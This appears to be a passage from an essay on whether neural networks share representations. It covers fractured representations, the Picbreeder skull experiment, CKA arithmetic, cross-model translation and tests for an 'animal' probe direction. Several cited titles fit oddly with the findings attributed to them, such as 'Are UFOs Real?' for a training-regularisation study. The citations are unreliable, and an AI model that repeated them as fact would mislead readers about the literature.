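*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* suggests that large language models may be fractured too, with separate mechanisms for the same operation, but the evidence is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese every time. GPT-4 got both right. It might have a single mechanism for adding, or several that together cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its correct answers. This matters for interpretation because a researcher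 who worked out how a fractured model adds pencils would not know how it adds chickens.

### Replies to the skull experiment

The bred skull is an unusual standard of comparison, because people guided its evolution. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain that Picbreeder favoured networks whose small changes produced variations that people found appealing. The skull's features may match human concepts because people selected for them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun in which AI models chose the pictures. The network behind one skull from that rerun was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no separate controls for features like the mouth or eyes.

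Other work suggests that gradient descent itself is not the cause. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, replaced its other weights with random ones and trained it in the usual way. Many of its units became symmetric. They got a similar result by starting with a densely connected network and repeatedly removing duplicate units and retraining, which cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three other ways of removing the same number of weights didn't work. The number of layers also had to be right, and the best number differed from picture to picture.

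The experiment changed each weight slightly and counted how often an AI model still recognised the picture. This measure is flawed because a weight with no effect on the picture would also count as a success. But the images of the units' activity support the same conclusion as the scores.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed a network's training goal but not its wiring. A second network learned to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity, and training penalised the first when its activity was hard to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular units. The method also sped up grokking. A small transformer learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems. Fractured representations therefore seem to be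 common under ordinary training but not inevitable, at least in small networks.

Whether the internal difference matters if the output is the same depends on what happens next. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original study, tested the effect on later learning. In their simplest case, a network computes the absolute value of $x$, which is symmetric around zero. A unified network can do this with a single weight $k$ for the slope on both sides:

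$$y = k\,\big(\max\{x,0\} + \max\{-x,0\}\big).$$

Networks were trained on positive inputs only, repeatedly moving towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original. Unified networks built by hand stayed more accurate on negative inputs than networks trained from scratch. If the change in slope was too large, the unified networks could also lose their symmetry.

This is evidence that entanglement causes forgetting, but it says less about fracture. Consider a network with a separate slope for each side,

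$$y = a\max\{x,0\} + b\max\{-x,0\},$$

in which only $a$ and $b$ can change. It is fractured, but it would pass the test perfectly, because training on positive inputs never changes $b$. It differs from the unified network only while the slope is altered. If training raises the slope to 1.2, the unified network applies 1.2 to negative inputs as well, while the fractured one keeps to 1. The unified network is right if the new rule is still symmetric and wrong if it isn't, much like the lumpers in Holton and colleagues' experiment.

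### Features with unequal shares of activity

Even when two systems compute the same features, a similarity score may mostly reflect one of those features. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that a network can compute two features equally well while the simpler one takes up a much larger share of its activity.

Some arithmetic shows what this does to CKA. Suppose a network computes a simple feature and a complex one that are independent of each other, and the simple one accounts for 90% of the variation in its activity. A second system that lacks the complex feature altogether would have a CKA of

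$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.99$$

with the first. A third system that computes both features, but with the shares reversed, would score only 0.22. Someone who wanted to know which systems compute the same things would draw the wrong conclusion from both scores.

The scores are right for some purposes. Spectral bias would lead the first two systems to learn many new tasks in similar ways from a few examples. But a feature with a small share can still be essential to what a network already does, as with the small J-space in Claude.

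### Translating between models

There is good evidence that some findings do carry over between models. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues described a simple way to translate between networks. They chose a set of reference inputs $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and described every other input by how similar its activity pattern was to each of theirs:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(f(x), f(a_1)),\, \dots,\, \cos(f(x), f(a_m))\big),$$

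where $\cos$ is the inner product of two patterns divided by their lengths. Rotating or rescaling a network's activity doesn't change $r(x)$. Two networks with the same geometry therefore give the same description of an input even if none of their units match, and a readout trained on one network's descriptions can work on the other's. The method let the researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training.

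That method requires both networks to process the same reference inputs, but in 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text representations from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs of texts. The translated representations kept enough information to reveal facts about the original documents, which would be impossible if the models' geometries were unrelated. However, the models had learned from human text, so the result doesn't show that such translation could work for a system with very different experience.

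Simon and colleagues also describe image generators of different designs, including a convolutional network and a transformer, that produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. They take this as strong evidence that the designs have similar inductive biases. They cite several studies that found similar individual neurons in different networks. In one of these, from 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found neurons that responded to the same visual patterns in image classifiers and image generators.

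*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) offers a possible reason for such agreement. Networks are usually trained on small random batches of examples, and the resulting noise acts like a penalty on solutions with large gradients. The paper proves that, in deep linear networks, this penalty selects one representation among many that would work equally well. Two networks that reach the best solution then have the same representation apart from rotation and scale, even if they differ in size and receive different forms of the same data.

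The skull experiment doesn't contradict this, because the theorem is about linear networks and the skull networks are nonlinear. Kumar and colleagues also compared a trained network with a bred one, not two trained networks. Networks trained by gradient descent might all be fractured in similar ways. Findings could then carry over between them even though their features didn't match human concepts.

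### An "animal" direction

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a linear readout that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activity, to tell whether a photograph shows an animal. It classifies about 95% of new photographs correctly. The layer's kernel also resembles that of an area in the human visual cortex, with a similarity score well above the level for shuffled photographs.

The layer therefore contains information that a linear readout can use to separate most photographs of animals from other photographs. If the two kernels were identical, a probe trained the same way on the brain recordings would make the same predictions, so the brain area would have such a direction too. But real kernels are never identical, and the brain area could lack the feature altogether if the feature accounts for little of the network's activity, as in the example with a CKA of 0.99. The researcher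 should therefore train a second probe on the brain recordings instead of relying on the similarity score.

Finding the direction does not show that the network uses it, just as finding the read-write signal in the chip's activity did not show what the chip did with it. The direction may track fur or grassy backgrounds instead of animals. The result also does not show that other models have the same direction, and each of these questions needs its own test.

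1. Intervention. The researcher shifts the layer's activity along the direction and checks whether the network's answers about animals change while its other answers stay the same. Shifts of equal size in random directions serve as a control. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on everything a researcher observes and still respond differently to an intervention, so no amount of extra probing can replace this test. A negative result would need care, because a fractured network might have a second mechanism for recognising animals.

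2. Unfamiliar inputs. Fish on a kitchen table, hairless cats, furry slippers and toy bears separate "animal" from fur and from outdoor scenes. People should judge the same pictures. If the probe agrees with them, and is also uncertain about the pictures that divide them, the label "animal" is much better supported than it was by ordinary photographs.

3. A second model. The researcher fits a rotation between the two models using only photographs without animals, then uses it to carry the direction into the second model. If the translated direction also detects animals, and shifting activity along it changes the second model's answers, the finding has carried over. The test is stronger if the second model has a different design and learned without human labels.

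Passing all three tests would justify using the word "animal" for the direction in both models. It would not show how either model detects an animal in a photograph, or that the brain does it in the same way. For the brain, the researcher would also need to change the activity of the matching neurons and observe the effect on behaviour, which is possible in some animals but rarely in people.
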